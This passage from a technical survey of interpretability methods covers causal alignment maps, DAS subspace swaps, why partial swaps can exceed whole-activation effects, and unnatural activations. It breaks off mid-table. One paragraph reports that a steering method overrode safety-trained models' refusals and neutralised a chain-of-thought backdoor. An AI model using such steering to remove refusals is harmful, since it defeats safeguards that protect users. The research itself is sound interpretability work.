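The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about alignment maps as a stronger version of this argument, because it holds even if the object must respond correctly to interventions.

They illustrate the problem with a small circuit for the hierarchical equality task. One variable, d₁, records whether the first two objects are equal. Another, d₂, contains the answer to the whole task, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. The output copies d₂ and ignores d₁. Now change coordinates to

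φ(d₁, d₂) = (d₁, 1 if d₁ = d₂, and 0 otherwise)

On every ordinary input, the second coordinate is 1 exactly when the last two objects are equal. The circuit now appears to compute the two equalities and then compare them.

Swaps agree with this description as well. Let the base be (A, A, B, B), where d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, and the source be (A, B, C, C), where d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0. Their new coordinates are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 1), which the inverse map turns into d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0. The output is "false", as it should be if only the first equality changed. But the circuit never used d₁. The swap changed the output by reading d₁ and rewriting d₂, which already held the finished answer.

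Geiger and colleagues accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives full control over its behaviour, but they deny that this is enough to explain the behaviour. On their view, a good explanation should predict what the system will do on new inputs and perhaps after further training. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging two equalities, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which finding causal variables in language models with linear maps helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

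This standard counts against the IOI maps, which failed on new names. It is less effective against parasites, since the map that connected topic to sentiment worked on new words. Its separating direction and steering direction were both general properties of Llama, so their combination also generalised. The small circuit would also pass, because it gives the right answer for any objects. Generalisation can therefore expose a lookup table, but finding a parasite requires checking whether the network itself connects what the map reads to what it writes.

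### Coordinate changes that keep variables separate

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine in advance which changes of coordinates are safe, rather than testing each map on new inputs. Their answer applies to a network whose coordinates already fall into known blocks, one for each variable. Blocks are useful because a variable may need several coordinates. For example, an SAE can split one concept across several features.

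They prove that any invertible change inside a block, however nonlinear, preserves the causal roles of the blocks. So does any reordering of the coordinates, provided one keeps track of where each block went, and so does any combination of the two. Any other invertible change breaks at least one causal description possible with those blocks.

For example, two variables x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, can be expressed in new coordinates y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Setting x₁ to 0 means writing a constant into one variable in the original coordinates, but copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ in the new ones. Writing a constant into y₁ instead would fix only whether x₁ and x₂ differ, so the value of x₁ would still depend on x₂.

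The result makes mixing between variables, rather than nonlinearity, the main concern. Even a highly nonlinear map is safe if it acts within a single block, but a linear map that mixes two blocks may not be. If gender and number occupied separate blocks, the parasite map that joined them would fall outside the safe class. A map outside that class can still preserve a particular description, though, so mixing alone does not prove a description wrong.

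Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer edits between separately trained networks. They generated data from two pairs of factors and trained autoencoders with one block for each pair. To change a factor, they edited its block in a reference network, then used a map between matching blocks to make the corresponding edit in another network. Four of ten other networks reconstructed the data well enough to use, and their edited outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions.

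This was a favourable test because the networks shared the additive structure of the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to factors. In a language model, nobody knows the blocks beforehand. The theorem can rule out a map that mixes known variables, but it cannot show that the blocks a search finds are the ones the network uses.

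## When a partial swap has more effect than the whole activation

In published results, swapping a learned subspace often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation at the same site, even though the whole-activation swap copies everything the subspace swap copies, and more.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several ways of choosing a single direction to swap, using 29 tasks about English grammar. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method's score was how far its swap moved the log odds towards the source's continuation, taken at the best position in each layer and averaged over layers. In Pythia-31m, swapping only the direction trained with DAS scored 5.82, while swapping the whole activation scored 2.44.

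As a control, they also trained DAS to produce the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" instead of the correct continuations. In Pythia-6.9b, DAS scored 9.95 on the real tasks and linear probes scored 3.42, but after the control scores were subtracted, DAS scored 2.48 and the probes 3.79. Much of DAS's lead therefore seems to come from having access to the outputs during training.

Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether a partial swap's extra effect over the whole-activation swap comes from the network or from the partial swap's training. They used the whole-activation swap as the reference because it has no trained parameters and transfers exactly what the network computed at the site.

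### Effects that add up

One of the two-digit networks already contains such an excess. Its hidden layer is (a + b, b) and its output is 10h₁ − 9h₂. These are the effects with (1, 2) as the base and (5, 3) as the source:

| Swap | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 53 | +41 |
| Neuron 1 | 62 | +50 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | −9 |

Swapping neuron 1 alone has more effect than swapping the whole layer because the whole-layer swap also changes neuron 2, which lowers the output. The larger effect doesn't make neuron 1 a good place to find the digit a, since correctly swapping a would raise the output by 40.

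The effects add up in the same way, at least approximately, in other networks. Let Δ = h_s − h_b again, and let w be the gradient of the output score, taken midway between the two activations. Adding a vector v to the base activation then changes the score by about w · v. A subspace swap adds PPᵀΔ, and swapping everything perpendicular to the subspace adds Δ − PPᵀΔ. Together these make Δ, so

w · PPᵀΔ + w · (Δ − PPᵀΔ) = w · Δ

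The effect of swapping the part plus the effect of swapping the rest equals the effect of swapping the whole activation. The part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when swapping only the rest would move the output in the opposite direction.

This result is first-order, so it ignores how the gradient changes along the way. It is exact for a linear network but can fail badly for a nonlinear one. In the network that multiplies its two neurons, each neuron had an effect of 2 and both together had an effect of 8.

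Sometimes the rest of the activation has a negative effect because it encodes a second variable whose change lowers the output. Suppose the base is (1, 2) and the source is (5, 0) in the original two-digit network, where the vectors for a and b are perpendicular. Swapping the whole layer raises the output from 12 to 50, an effect of 38. Swapping only the subspace for a gives 52, an effect of 40, which is correct for a = 5 and b = 2. The effect of the whole swap is smaller because it also changes b from 2 to 0. Interpreting an excess therefore requires checking whether a second variable like b or the chosen direction caused it.

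### The largest effect of one direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which a partial swap has more effect than the whole activation, without a second variable. Suppose the source changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The second coordinate affects the output but has the same value on both inputs. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ = 1.

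Swapping along a unit vector d adds d(d · Δ) to the base activation, so its effect is

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at d = (0.924, 0.383). Swapping along d changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354), with an effect of 1.207. The remaining change is (0.146, −0.354), with an effect of −0.207. The swap along d moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though both inputs have the same value there. Swapping the rest would move it back.

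The size of the largest excess depends only on the angle θ between w and Δ. If φ is the angle from Δ to d, the effect is

e(d) = ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ)

Swapping along Δ itself (φ = 0) or along w (φ = θ) gives the same effect as swapping the whole activation. Every direction between them gives more, and the maximum is at φ = θ/2:

largest effect / effect of the whole = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

| Angle between w and Δ | Largest effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole |
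|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
| 80° | 3.38 |
| 85° | 6.24 |

At 90°, the whole activation has no effect but a single direction still can, which is the form of the illusion that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

A learned direction d is used for many pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The eigenvalues of M add up to the average effect of the whole activation, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect of any one direction. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. If all pairs have the same two possible answers, their gradients at the end of the network point in almost the same direction, and the angle formula still works with the average change.

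If the answers differ between pairs, swapping along one direction may not be enough. Suppose that w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1 on each pair, but swapping along any single direction has an average effect of ½.

### How the loss chooses the direction

The network and the inputs fix the range of possible effects, and the training loss determines where in that range a learned direction falls. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, −log p(y_s), where y_s is the source's answer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) still uses this loss. The loss reaches zero only when the swapped network gives y_s a probability of 1. If the network gives y_s a lower probability when run on the source, a swap can reduce the loss by making y_s more probable than it is in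 that run.

A squared-error loss can instead be used to train a swap to produce a particular effect. If the swap has effect e on a pair with total effect T, the loss (e − T)² penalises overshooting T as well as falling short of it.

Another option is to match the source's whole output distribution. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, do this in Concept DAS (CDAS). Their loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the swapped distribution p and the source's distribution q:

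JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q)

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that the model gives Paris, Rome and Madrid probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the source, and that the base's answer is Rome. The three losses rank possible results of a swap differently:

| Paris, Rome, Madrid after the swap | Cross-entropy | Squared error in log odds | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
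|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 6.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.40, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.12 |

Cross-entropy gives the best score to the second result, which overshoots the source. Squared error only compares Paris with Rome, so it cannot distinguish the first result from the third, where the model gives Madrid the highest probability. Of the three measures, only the divergence gives its best score only to the source's own distribution.

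Bao and colleagues designed CDAS for steering, or changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its activations. They argue that methods that maximise the probability of a preferred output tend to overfit and sometimes produce unnatural text. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, CDAS did not always beat methods trained on preferences, though it may gain more from larger models. In two case studies, it overrode the refusals of safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor in a model's chain of thought, while keeping the models generally useful.

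### Results at the last activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks, including those of *CausalGym*, movie reviews, facts about cities and other entities, and indirect object identification. The 14 models came from six families and had 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and task, they trained a single direction with each loss, using the same three random starting directions.

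The analysis began at the readout, the last layer's output at the last position. Swapping this whole activation gives exactly the total effect T, so a partial swap with a larger effect changes the output more than running the network on the source input would.

With cross-entropy, DAS had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. It exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction clearly could exceed it. With squared error, its median distance from T was 3.0%. CDAS had a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T. The starting directions were the same, so the large differences come from the loss.

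The angle formula was also accurate. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. Using angles measured on the training pairs, the formula predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, whose capped logits make the first-order approximation less accurate.

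Of the 28 exceptions, 27 were tasks in which the base's answer was always "ever". A swap can raise the log odds by raising the logit of the source's answer or by lowering that of the base's answer. With cross-entropy, lowering the logit of the base's answer reduces the loss in proportion to that answer's probability. The models gave "ever" a median probability of less than 1%, so lowering its logit further would have reduced the loss very little.

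Tanyel and Ayvaz tested several other explanations for the excess:

- Training may have stopped too early. After ten passes over the data instead of one, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in 1,102 of the 1,124 combinations.
- The pairs may contain a second variable, as in the example with the digits (5, 0). Some grammar pairs change the noun as well as its number, such as "senators" and "minister". The researchers rebuilt these pairs to change only the number, and the excess remained in all 84 combinations. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero.
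- The directions may fit only the training pairs. On new sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names, the effect exceeded T in all 13 models tested.

A held-out test cannot remove an excess that is common to all pairs, because a direction that overshoots on every training pair will probably overshoot on similar new pairs too. The median effect fell to 0.45 times T when the test pairs had a different grammatical construction, and to 0.83 times T when they came from a different sentiment template. In many of these cases, no single direction clearly exceeded T any more.

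Swapping larger subspaces did not remove the excess either. For tasks with two answers, the theory predicts the same maximum effect for every subspace smaller than the whole activation, and the results for up to 64 dimensions agreed closely. In the indirect object task with twenty names, swapping a single direction had a median effect of only 0.15 to 0.23 times T, depending on the model, because the answers differed between pairs. With 16 dimensions, the effect exceeded T in every case.

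IIA only partly reflects these differences. At the readout, the median IIA per model was 96% to 100% for swaps learned with cross-entropy, 86% to 94% for those learned with squared error, and 93% to 97% for the whole-activation swap, whose IIA is the network's accuracy on the source inputs. A learned swap can therefore score above the network's own accuracy, but if the whole-activation swap gets every pair right, IIA cannot register a larger effect.

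### Results inside the network

Most sites in a network carry only part of the total effect, so the researchers had to measure the effect of swapping the whole activation at each site. They mapped 78 tasks in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, testing each region of the sentence at every second layer.

Swapping only the direction found by cross-entropy DAS had significantly more effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at these places was 0.14 times T. In one movie review, the source changes "sweet" and "cherished" to negative words. Swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.09 times T, while swapping only the DAS direction there had an effect of 0.86 times T.

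A site may matter only in combination with another, so swapping it alone would understate its role. The researchers therefore also measured how much each site added when swapped together with one other region of the same layer, and used the larger value as the reference. DAS still exceeded this reference at 15,998 places. At 4,300 places, it had a positive effect where the reference showed none. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times T.

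Much of the excess depended on changes in attention. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their base-run values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, but the whole-activation swaps kept 90% of their summed effect. At the verb, the effect of swapping the DAS direction fell from 0.86T to 0.09T. That swap had made the last word attend more to the verb, so more of the altered information reached the output.

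The same geometry applies here. If a is the gradient of the match between a head's query and key with respect to the activation, swapping the whole activation changes the match by about a · Δ, and swapping along d changes it by about (a · d)(d · Δ). With a = (0, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), swapping the whole activation leaves the match unchanged, while swapping along the direction halfway between a and Δ raises it by ½. This calculation explains how a learned swap can draw attention to a position the network would otherwise mostly ignore, but it did not predict where this happened any better than simple measures such as the size of Δ.

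The loss's target also affected how far partial swaps exceeded the whole activation's effect. With a squared error toward the total effect T, the median excess was 0.09T, almost as large as the 0.11T with cross-entropy. This loss trains each site to produce the total effect, even if the site normally carries only a small part of it. CDAS has the same problem, because its target is the source's full output distribution. Changing the squared error's target to the effect of the whole activation at the same site removed most of the excess.

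Even directions that were not trained on effects could have more effect than the whole activation. Outside the indirect object task, the difference of class means had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole activation, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the summed effect, as expected from the angle formula.

### A second look at published results

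The published *CausalGym* scores contain an error that could have partly explained why a partial swap had more effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code exchanges the token positions of the base and the source. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks, where the two sentences can differ in token length. But DAS also beat the whole activation on the other ten tasks, at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the 19 affected tasks with corrected code on the five smallest models. Probes and differences of means rose to about the level of the whole activation, while DAS still scored a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times as high.

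The excess can also change which words seem to matter in a map of the network. One task uses sentences that begin with "No" or "The" and should continue with "any" or "some". In Pythia-1b, whole-activation swaps had their largest effect at the first word up to layer 3, then at later words. Swaps along the best DAS direction had their largest effect at the first word until layer 8. From layer 6, their effect there was 1.1 to 1.4 times T, while swapping the whole activation had an effect of at most 0.06 times T. The DAS map alone would suggest that the first word's activation still matters in layers where the network makes almost no use of it.

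Another published example is less certain. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges et al., 2024) reported that swapping a sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b gave 109.8% of the total effect, compared with exactly 100% for swapping the whole layer. A rerun gave 114.7%, but the interval was 85.0% to 137.4%, so swapping the direction may not have more effect than swapping the whole layer.

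### Comparing a learned swap with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-activation effect beside every learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of the whole activation at the same site, by itself and in combination with another region, and use the larger value as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, do not count the excess as stronger evidence about the site.
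3. If the learned swap has an effect but the reference does not, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the learned swap with fixed attention weights. The whole check takes at most five swapped passes per test pair at each site, besides the passes for choosing the other region. Here are some results for the movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of T:

| Site | DAS | DAS with fixed attention | Whole activation |
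|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 2.98 | 1 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | 0.006 | about 0 |

At "sweet", a DAS swap has about the same effect as swapping the whole activation. At "cherished", most of the DAS swap's effect is in excess of the whole swap's effect, and this excess passes through attention. Fixing attention does not remove the excess at the readout, because no attention layers follow the readout.

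The check tests only the size of an effect, so a direction that represents the wrong variable, such as a parasite feature with a modest effect, can still pass. The reference also covers only the last token of each region and at most one other region, so it can miss information that the network spreads more widely.

The comparison is also harder to interpret when a swap should change only one of several variables. Mueller and colleagues test whether a swap can change one attribute of a city without changing the others, and half of their test prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. Swapping the whole activation does badly on this test because it transfers every attribute. As with the digits (5, 0), a correct swap of one variable can also have more effect than swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this difficulty because the target in their experiments is always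 the source's own answer.

For sparse features and nonlinear maps, the effects of swapping the parts need not add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation, even to first order, but one can still compare each part's effect with that of the whole. For example, the nonlinear methods that Arad and colleagues evaluated may outperform DAS because they localise better or because their partial swaps exceed the effect of the whole swap by more, and IIA alone does not show which.

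## Swaps that create states the network does not reach

A whole-activation swap writes a vector that the network computed on some input, but a partial swap writes a mixture of two such vectors, and there may be no input that produces the mixture. In the two-digit network, swapping neuron 1 gave a hidden state that would require the digits 3.5 and 4.5. The network's response to such a state may be weak evidence of how it handles real inputs.

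Whole-activation swaps can still create states the network does not reach. The network produced the copied vector on a real input, but the activations at the other positions come from a different input.

### Combining two natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates can create unnatural states even in a very simple case. Suppose that the natural activations, meaning those that real inputs produce, fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Write the source activation as c + u and the base activation as c + v. Copying only the first coordinate from the source gives

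Swap(h_b, h_s) = c + (u₁, v₂)

which lies at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre. If the source is the rightmost point of the disc, u = (r, 0), and the base is the topmost point, v = (0, r), the result is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √2 · r, about 41% more than the radius.

These two points are the extreme case. For two points drawn uniformly from the disc, the swap lands outside the disc about 9% of the time. If the natural activations lie only on the circle, as they might for the months of the year, half of the swaps between random points land outside the circle and nearly all the others land inside it. Rotating the coordinates first does not help, because a disc has the same shape after any rotation.

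Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that coordinate swaps always stay within the set of natural activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Swaps can build any such combination by starting from a natural activation with the right first coordinate and copying in each remaining coordinate from a natural activation that has the right value there. If no swap leaves the set, this combination must be in it too. The only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes aligned with the axes.

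The two-digit network meets the condition after rotation because each rotated coordinate depends on one digit and all 100 pairs of digits occur. Swapping digit a therefore always gives the state of a real input. A swap cannot always do this when the variables are linked in the data. Swapping a city's country but keeping its continent, for example, could require a city in both Japan and Europe. No such city exists, so even a perfect swap may have to create an unnatural state.

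### Measurements in language models

To see how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods, of which only the last is a swap in the strict sense:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 contexts.
- SAE reconstruction replaces each activation with the SAE's approximation of it. They used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
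- Boundless DAS swaps a learned subspace. They used 1,000 swapped activations from the price-range experiment with Alpaca.

Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between natural activations and those produced by each of the three methods. This is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ somewhat, so they used the distance between such samples as the baseline. The distances for all three methods exceeded it. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because the distance does not show whether the later layers respond to the difference.

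Some studies report much smaller departures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked the activations in its experiments on Gemma 3, which included patching, steering and adding noise. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Most pairs of natural activations at the same position had a similarity of at least 0.997 and a length ratio between 0.90 and 1.11. The alterations were of similar size at different positions but had their effect at a specific one, which is evidence against general disruption as the cause. The high similarity is weaker evidence, because if almost all natural activations point in nearly the same direction, an unnatural mixture of two of them probably will too.

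### Departures that later layers ignore

Suppose a swap produces h + v, where h is a natural activation and v is the departure from it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't affect the layer's output. Such vectors form the null space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything the network computes after the swap site. They call a departure behaviourally null if adding it to any natural activation in a chosen set leaves the network's output unchanged.

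A swap can also leave the behaviour unchanged even though it creates a combination of values that no input produces. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate p, and p is 1 when another variable q is low and 3 when q is high. Copying p from an input with low q into one with high q gives p = 1 and a high q. This combination never occurs normally, but p is still positive, so the output stays the same. The swap correctly shows that the output does not depend on the size of p.

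Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim the swap is meant to support. A departure in the null space of W cannot affect a claim about the layer's output. But it can change the products of individual weights and activations, even though those changes cancel in the sum, so it could mislead someone studying those products. Similarly, a departure that has no effect on the final output can still change the layers in between. Sometimes the departure is deliberate, because testing whether the network ignores a direction requires moving the activation along it.

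### Pathways that only a swap activates

A departure can be harmful if it produces the expected output by a route that real inputs do not use. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network with four neurons and the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

The sign of y determines the class. On every real input, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and the class depends only on the other two neurons. Let the base activation be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source activation be (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Swapping neuron 2 creates the state (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the output to −1, which gives the source's class. Someone who suspected that neuron 2 determines the class would count this as a success. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, though it could arise if the inputs vary in only a few directions.

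Another of their examples needs no cancellation. Four neurons feed three units, each of which replaces negative values with 0:

- z₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- z₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- z₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is positive. There are two natural activations for each class, and mean-difference patching adds the average difference between A and B, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to those of class B:

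| Activation | Four neurons | Three units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

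Patching changes both answers to "A", but it changes the first input's answer only through z₃, which is 0 on every real input. An ordinary swap can also activate z₃. Copying the first neuron from one A activation into the other gives (1, 1, 1, 0), for which z₃ = 1.

Such a pathway can also change behaviour that the test does not cover. Suppose that a later layer chooses between three answers, with the scores

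- A: z₁ + z₂ + 0.5z₃
- B: 0.25
- C: z₃ + k − 1

where k comes from another part of the context. For the first patched input, A and B both score 0.25, and the network resolves ties in favour of A. C wins as soon as k exceeds 0.75. On the real inputs, where z₃ = 0, C cannot win unless k exceeds 1.25. If k stays below 0.75 throughout the experiment, the patch seems to work perfectly, and the error appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend testing a swap in several and reporting any departure outside the null space.

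### A direction made of two unrelated parts

A learned subspace swap can open an unused pathway by combining two directions, even though swapping either one alone would have no effect. The disconnected direction differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The dormant direction affects the output but has the same value on both inputs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

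In the simplest case, the activations on the two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), which is at a right angle to the output's gradient w = (0, 1). The output depends only on the second coordinate, so swapping the whole activation has no effect. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, (1, 1)/√2, adds (½, ½) to the base activation and changes the output by ½. The second coordinate is the same on both inputs, but it changes because the swap direction combines it with the first coordinate, which differs.

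Makelov and colleagues also construct a network that copies its input x to its output, with hidden layer (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 5. Swapping the third neuron or the whole layer also gives 5, so one cannot tell the illusory direction apart from the neuron that carries the signal from the output alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that comparing the effect of swapping along the direction with that of swapping the whole activation does not reveal the illusion either, because the two effects are equal.

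Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads pass information to the name mover heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from its output.

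The researchers trained one direction with DAS to exchange the name position at this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then split each direction into a part that affects later computations and a part that does not. For the residual stream, they counted only effects on the queries of the three name movers. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name, and how often the model then chose the repeated name:

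| What they swapped | Reduction, MLP | Answers changed, MLP | Reduction, residual stream | Answers changed, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, even though that part does nothing by itself. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so simple overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

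Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. The signal passing through the residual stream also enters the MLP, so some of its neurons vary with the signal even if the layer has no role in the task. The MLP's output weights can usually produce the vector that the later component responds to. A learned direction only has to combine activity that varies with the signal and activity that produces this vector. In GPT-2, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

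### The reply and the remaining dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that a disconnected part does not make a direction illusory. The earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and these need not be perpendicular to the null space of the later weights, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part too.

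They support this with the copying network, where even the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they apply the swap formula to the connected part alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the neuron would count as an illusion even though it carries the signal.

However, this calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, but the swap formula assumes a length of 1. After rescaling, the connected part has the full effect and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the neuron look even more illusory, but it removes their counterexample. Their doubts about the test still hold, because in this network the illusory direction passes it too. Its connected part also lies along (0, 2, 1), so after rescaling it also gives 5.

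They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find the variable. A large relative change in the logit difference can be tiny in absolute terms. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their original paper. They argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so an effect of nearly 50% from one of them is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer, because three such components together would change it.

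Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues is easier to fault. They trained a separate direction in GPT-2 XL for each pair of facts, for example to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair might fit only that pair. The hypothesised algorithm is also trivial, because it only has to return the source input's answer.

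The two groups largely agree about the geometry, and both found that the residual stream after layer 8 contains the name position. They disagree about what an effect like the one in the MLP means. One can describe the illusory direction as half of a pair whose effects normally cancel. In the simplest case above, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½ and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −½. Perhaps the MLP contains two such subspaces, and the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues find it more plausible that the MLP has no role, because illusory directions exist even with random weights and nearly every MLP along the path would have to contain a cancelling pair. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example of such a pair as a discovery about the network's latent structure.

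Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that comparing the swap's effect with that of swapping the whole activation does not settle this question, because the comparison measures how large the excess is but not what it means. For the MLP direction, swapping the whole activation has no effect in the intended direction, so by this measure all of the 46.7% is excess. Swapping along the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful, also has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, though by a smaller margin.

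Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries all the information that passes from layer to layer at a position. They also recommend checking which components write to a learned direction and which use it. In GPT-2, the S-inhibition heads write to the direction learned in the residual stream, as expected from the known circuit.

### Training swaps to stay near natural states

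Grant and colleagues tested a remedy called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced earlier. It sets a training target for the swapped activation as well as for the output. For example, if the swap should replace the digit a in the base (1, 2) with the one from the source (5, 3), the target is the activation the network computes on the real input (5, 2). If several inputs have the right values, the target is the average of their activations.

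Write h_swap for the swapped activation and h_CL for the target. The loss is

L_CL = ½‖h_swap − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_swap, h_CL)

It penalises both the distance between the two vectors and the difference in their directions. For DAS, the total loss is L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε sets the weight on closeness to natural activations.

They first added this loss to Boundless DAS in the price-range experiment with Alpaca. The data contained few inputs with the right combinations of values, so they generated a suitable input for each pair. With small values of ε, the swapped activations moved closer to the natural ones and the IIA stayed about the same. The original method's swapped activations were therefore further from natural ones than they needed to be to reach that accuracy.

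They then tested a modified version on artificial data. It applies the loss only to the coordinates that represent the variables, and it needs no training on outputs. The data had ten classes arranged in a 2 × 5 grid, with 16 additional dimensions of noise. A small network learned to classify the points, and the researchers trained linear alignment maps on its inputs. These are the results on classes that they had held out when training the maps:

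| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
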